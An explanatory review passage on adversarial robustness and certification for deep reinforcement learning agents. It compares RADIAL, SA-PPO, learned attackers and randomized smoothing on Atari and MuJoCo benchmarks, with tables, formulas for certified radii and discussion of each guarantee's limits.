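Training length could also have distorted the comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their MuJoCo agents for 4,096,000 steps, about twice the two million that Zhang and colleagues used for Hopper and Walker2D. The SA-PPO agents in RADIAL's comparison appear to have been trained for the longer period too, in which case neither method had an advantage there. The difference does matter when the scores come from different papers, as on Hopper, where Zhang and colleagues' agent reached its higher score with about half the training.

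When nobody was attacking, RADIAL agents earned less reward than ordinary PPO agents on their training levels in CoinRun and Jumper, two of the ProcGen games.

### What the training cost

Computing bounds at every update is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to train an ordinary DQN on one graphics card and about 50 hours for the "convex" version of SA-DQN. They combined IBP with a tighter but slower method because IBP's loose bounds can make training unstable when it is used alone. RADIAL's results show that IBP can be good enough for these networks.

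Oikarinen and colleagues say their training needs 2 to 10 times less computation than earlier methods. Their measurements support the lower end of that range. They report that the robust part of Atari training was six times faster, but total training took 17 hours for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN, a factor of about two. The 17 hours include training an ordinary DQN, because RADIAL starts from a finished agent. On MuJoCo, RADIAL-PPO needed two-thirds of SA-PPO's computation, a factor of only 1.5.

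The number of training steps matters as well as the hours on a graphics card. RADIAL-DQN used 6 million steps of ordinary training and 4.5 million of robust training, while SA-DQN used 6 million in all. The extra steps matter little in a simulator, but on a physical machine every step takes real time and causes wear, so SA-DQN could be the more practical method there.

### Using both penalties

Later researchers found that adding the SA penalty to RADIAL made agents more robust than RADIAL alone. Andam and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a new limit they prove on the reward an attacker can take away. The first part of the limit is RADIAL's PPO loss without the clipping, which measures how bad the attacker's preferred actions are in the states the agent normally visits. The second part is the SA penalty, which is needed because a changed action also leads to states the agent would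 not normally visit, where that measure may no longer hold. So penalizing changes that look harmless, which seemed wasteful in a single state, has some use over a whole episode.

The SA penalty is still in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robust reinforcement learning, includes a method that combines it with an attacker trained alongside the agent. The right weight for the penalty varies widely between tasks. The library sets it to 0.3 for Hopper and Walker2D but 0.03 for Half Cheetah. Developers usually find the weight by training many agents with different values. Andam and colleagues instead adjust it during training, raising it when the agent's reward under attack falls below a target and lowering it when the agent meets the target.

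## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks, and what can be guaranteed?

Most of the published scores for RADIAL and SA-PPO come from tests against PGD and MAD. Neither attack takes future reward into account, so a better attacker might do more harm. Researchers can check this by building such attackers or by computing a worst case that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### Measuring the worst case

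Zhang and colleagues reported an action certification rate for SA-DQN in 2020. This is the share of steps at which output bounds prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a high rate does not ensure a high reward, since one early mistake can ruin an episode. An agent with a low rate can also still score well. In Pong, with a budget of 1/255, RADIAL-A3C had a rate of only 0.755, yet it won 21–0 even when it took the worst of the actions that the bounds did not rule out.

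The rate also doesn't measure how good the actions are. In Freeway, SA-DQN had a rate of 1 and scored 30, while RADIAL-DQN had a rate of 0.998 and scored 33.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a different measure, Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which plays out a whole episode:

1. In the current state, compute every action's Q-value and its lower and upper bounds under perturbations within the budget.
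2. Find the highest of the lower bounds, and list every action whose upper bound reaches it. Any other action is certain to lose to at least one rival, so no attack can cause it.
3. Take the listed action with the lowest Q-value.
4. Add the reward to the total, move to the next state and repeat until the episode ends.

In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under a PGD attack of 1/255, but its GWC was 0. RADIAL-DQN's GWC was 45,770.

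GWC is an estimate because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst episode. Finding a true lower limit requires trying every sequence of possible actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for the first 80 frames of Freeway, checking whether the agent always scored its first point. GWC matched the exhaustive search at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, its estimate was too high in 3 of 40 episodes.

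GWC can also be too low, because loose bounds include actions that no real perturbation could cause. The ordinary A3C agent that kept its score of 21 in Pong under PGD had a GWC of −21. The difference could be due to either a weakness that PGD failed to expose or loose bounds.

### Attackers that learn

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a small test of RADIAL-PPO against the 2020 attack by Weng and others, with a three-step forecast and a budget of 0.075. On all three MuJoCo robots, the reward was within 6 per cent of the reward under MAD. They called the result preliminary and noted that tuning the dynamics model could make the attack stronger.

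Four of the seven researchers who developed SA-PPO presented a stronger attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They used PPO to train an approximation of the worst possible attacker for a fixed agent. The attacker is a second neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the budget. Training the attacker doesn't require the agent's weights, but it does require many interactions with the agent.

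| Robot (budget) | Agent | No attack | MAD | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,076 |
| Walker2D (0.05) | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant (0.15) | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 |
| Half Cheetah (0.15) | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,028 |

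The negative scores come from robots that the attacker tricked into running backwards. SA-PPO still helped on every robot, but MAD had made it look much safer than it was on Hopper and Ant.

Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the weakness does not come from neural networks. They built a small grid with a target and several traps, and gave the agent an exact table of the best moves. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided nearly all the harm. RADIAL and SA-PPO make the network less sensitive to its input but do not give the agent a memory.

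Zhang and colleagues alternated between training an agent with memory and training an attacker against it, a method they call ATLA. With the SA penalty added, the agent's lowest reward under six kinds of attack was 4,806 on Half Cheetah, compared with 3,028 for SA-PPO, and 1,772 on Hopper, compared with 1,076 for SA-PPO.

In PA-AD, a 2022 attack from another group, a learned network picks the direction in which to push the agent's action, and a gradient calculation then finds the change to the observation that pushes the action that way. The network chooses only among changes to the action, which are far simpler than changes to thousands of pixels.

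### RADIAL under the new attacks

Weng's own group later tested RADIAL against both of these attacks. For each PPO method, Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents on Walker and Hopper and attacked one with median performance in four ways, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075. They scaled the rewards so that 1 is the best result in the comparison, then averaged the two tasks. Under each method's worst attack, RADIAL-PPO scored 0.133 and ordinary PPO scored 0.132, so RADIAL's training gave almost no protection on this measure.

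However, the retrained RADIAL agent was poor at Walker even without an attack. It earned 2,221, while the agent in RADIAL's own paper earned 5,252, so the Walker result may be weak evidence about the original agent. Hopper is a fairer test because the retrained agent earned 3,291 without an attack, fairly close to the original's 3,738. The learned attacker cut the retrained agent's score to 900 and ordinary PPO's to 695.

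RADIAL-DQN did better. Its average score over three Atari games was 0.947 under a PGD attack of 0.01 per pixel, where an ordinary DQN scored 0. It fell to 0.337 at 0.03 and 0.210 at 0.05. Nearly all of the 0.210 came from Freeway, and in Pong the agent lost every point. Oikarinen and colleagues had trained the agent to withstand perturbations of up to 1/255, or about 0.004, so its score stayed high at two and a half times that size but dropped sharply at eight times.

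### Choosing actions by vote

S-DQN and S-PPO use randomized smoothing, which combines a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Earlier researchers had smoothed agents only after training, and the noise made the agents play much worse. When Sun and colleagues smoothed RADIAL-DQN this way, its clean score fell from 0.926 to 0.310.

S-DQN handles the noise by placing a denoiser, a network that cleans up the image, in front of an existing Q-network. Training changes only the denoiser and reduces the sum of two errors. The first is the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original. The second is the usual DQN error with the cleaned image as input, which teaches the denoiser to preserve details that affect the Q-values. When the agent plays, the denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, and the Q-network picks the action with the highest Q-value for that copy.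 The agent takes the action picked most often. Without the denoiser, training failed, and the agent lost 21–0 in Pong.

S-PPO needs no denoiser because PPO agents tolerate noise better. During and after training, it takes the median of the motor commands over the noisy copies, since a few extreme outputs hardly affect a median.

To test S-DQN, Sun and colleagues had to build a stronger attack. Ordinary PGD computes its gradients without the noise the agent adds, so their Smoothed Attack adds fresh noise of the same strength before each gradient step. In Freeway, with a budget of 0.05, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's score only from 34 to 32, while the Smoothed Attack lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, S-DQN scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the Smoothed Attack. For S-PPO, adding noise to the attacks made no significant difference.

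The first table gives average scores in the three Atari games under PGD, or its smoothed version for the smoothed agents.

| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.210 |
| S-DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.601 | 0.377 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.735 |

The second gives the results for Walker and Hopper.

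| Agent | No attack | MAD | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.870 | 0.595 | 0.132 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.133 |
| SA-PPO | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.266 |
| S-PPO | 0.929 | 0.804 | 0.226 |
| S-PPO with RADIAL's loss | 0.709 | 0.641 | 0.262 |
| S-PPO with the SA penalty | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.604 |

Smoothing worked best when combined with the older methods. Without them, S-DQN did worse than RADIAL-DQN at attack budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, and S-PPO's worst score was below SA-PPO's. The Atari scores under attack are averages of only five episodes, so small differences between them mean little.

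Voting also takes time. In Pong, S-DQN took 0.115 seconds per decision with 100 noisy copies and 0.009 seconds with five. Five copies were enough for a high reward when the agent was not under attack, but a useful guarantee needs more.

### A guarantee for one action

Let *p*₁ be the winning action's share of the votes, *p*₂ the runner-up's share, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Sun and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

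*R* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can change the agent's choice in that state. *R* is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, a share of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and a share of 0.1 becomes −1.28.

The proof uses the fact that a perturbation of size *r* can move each of these positions by at most *r*/σ. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the positions are 2.56 apart. The perturbation can lower the winner and raise the runner-up by at most 10*r* each, so the winner stays ahead as long as 20*r* is less than 2.56. This gives a certified radius of 0.128.

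This assumes that the shares are exact. With 100 votes, Sun and colleagues allow for sampling error by subtracting 0.122 from the winner's share and adding it to the runner-up's, which reduces the radius in the example to 0.076. Even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only 0.116. In Pong and Freeway, where they used σ = 0.1, S-DQN built on RADIAL reached radii of 0.104 and 0.113, close to that limit, so the number of votes restricted the guarantee more than the agent did.

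A shift of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has an ℓ2 size of 0.329, almost three times the largest of these radii. Sun and colleagues do not state their image size, but they built on RADIAL's agents, which use 84 by 84. If their images are the same size, the guarantee does not cover the attack that made an ordinary DQN lose 21–0 in Pong. The guarantee would cover a change of 1/255 in about 830 of the 7,056 pixels. By the same formula, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would certify a radius of only 0.225. More noise would increase the radius, but raising σ to 0.15 cut S-DQN's clean score in Freeway from 34 to 26.

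### From one action to a whole episode

Almost any perturbation shifts a continuous command slightly, so Sun and colleagues guarantee a range. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can move S-PPO's median command no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the commands from the noisy copies, before the allowance for sampling error. The range is narrow if those commands are close together. The guarantee doesn't establish that every command in the range is safe.

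A third guarantee covers total reward. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with noise but no attacker and ranked them by total reward. If the perturbations over an episode have a combined ℓ2 size of *B*, the median reward under attack cannot fall below the reward at percentile Φ(−*B*/σ) of that ranking, again before the allowance for sampling error. On Walker, a budget of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a *B* of 0.316, which corresponds to the 6th percentile. At that budget, S-PPO with the SA penalty had a guaranteed reward of 4,420, close to its clean reward of 4,566. An ordinary PPO agent smoothed after training had a guaranteed reward of 657.

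These budgets are tiny. The attacks on Walker could change each of its 17 readings by up to 0.075 at every step, a combined ℓ2 size of 0.31, which is about 31 times the guaranteed budget. In the Atari games, the largest budget was 0.005 per frame, barely enough to change one pixel by one step of brightness.

The guarantee for RoadRunner is also statistically weak. With σ = 0.05 and the largest budget, the formula depends on a score so low that it would occur about once in 3.5 million episodes, which is too rare to estimate from 1,000 episodes. The reported guarantee of 14,001 is in effect the lowest score in the sample.

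The proof also treats an episode's perturbations as a single list, chosen independently of the noise the agent draws. Kumar, Levine and Feizi had shown in 2022 that guarantees for classifiers do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, and they proved a bound on reward that holds when the attacker adapts during the episode.

*Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, a 2019 work by Wang and colleagues that appeared at ICML in 2020, aims to guarantee something about the state of the machine itself, which none of these other guarantees does. The method starts by assuming that the sensor readings stay within a certain range. Output bounds then give the range of commands the network could issue, and control theory gives the range of readings that those commands and the perturbations could produce. If the resulting range fits inside the assumed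 one, the system can never leave the assumed range. If not, the algorithm tries a larger starting range, and it gives up once the range exceeds the safety limit.

On the pole-balancing task, the traditional method could certify errors of up to 0.014 degrees in the measured angle. Wang and colleagues certified errors of about 0.074 degrees while keeping the pole within 0.7 degrees of upright. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random noise never tilted the pole by more than 0.073 degrees. A deliberate attack that matched the system's natural rhythm tilted it by 0.44 degrees.

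The guarantee requires a linear model of the machine and a limit on that model's error. The network had only 16 units in each hidden layer.

### Newer guarantees and other kinds of change

Sun and colleagues planned to use certificates during training next. A different group, Wang, Moore and colleagues, did so in 2025 in *CAMP in the Odyssey*. They train the policy with a loss related to the certified radius in each state, so that the agent learns to make choices that are hard for an attacker to change. They report up to twice the certified expected return of earlier methods.

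An agent with a guaranteed average reward can still occasionally fail badly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify a score that is roughly the average reward minus a penalty for its variance. In tests that included balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees, especially at large attack budgets, but too much caution lowered them. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, on the grounds that an early error affects everything that follows.

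All of these methods alter only what the agent observes. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) altered the environment itself. They placed a few extra onions or dishes on the counters in the cooking game Overcooked before play began, and the agents' rewards dropped significantly. They list RADIAL among the defences that would struggle against such changes because those defences were designed for a different threat.

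Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, writing that RADIAL deals only with norm-bounded perturbations and not with changing conditions in the environment. They warned that terms such as "robustness" "may sound very convincing to a non-expert". They also avoid calling RADIAL a "certified defense" because training with output bounds provides no certificate for data the agent has not yet seen; the bounds cover only the states for which they are computed.
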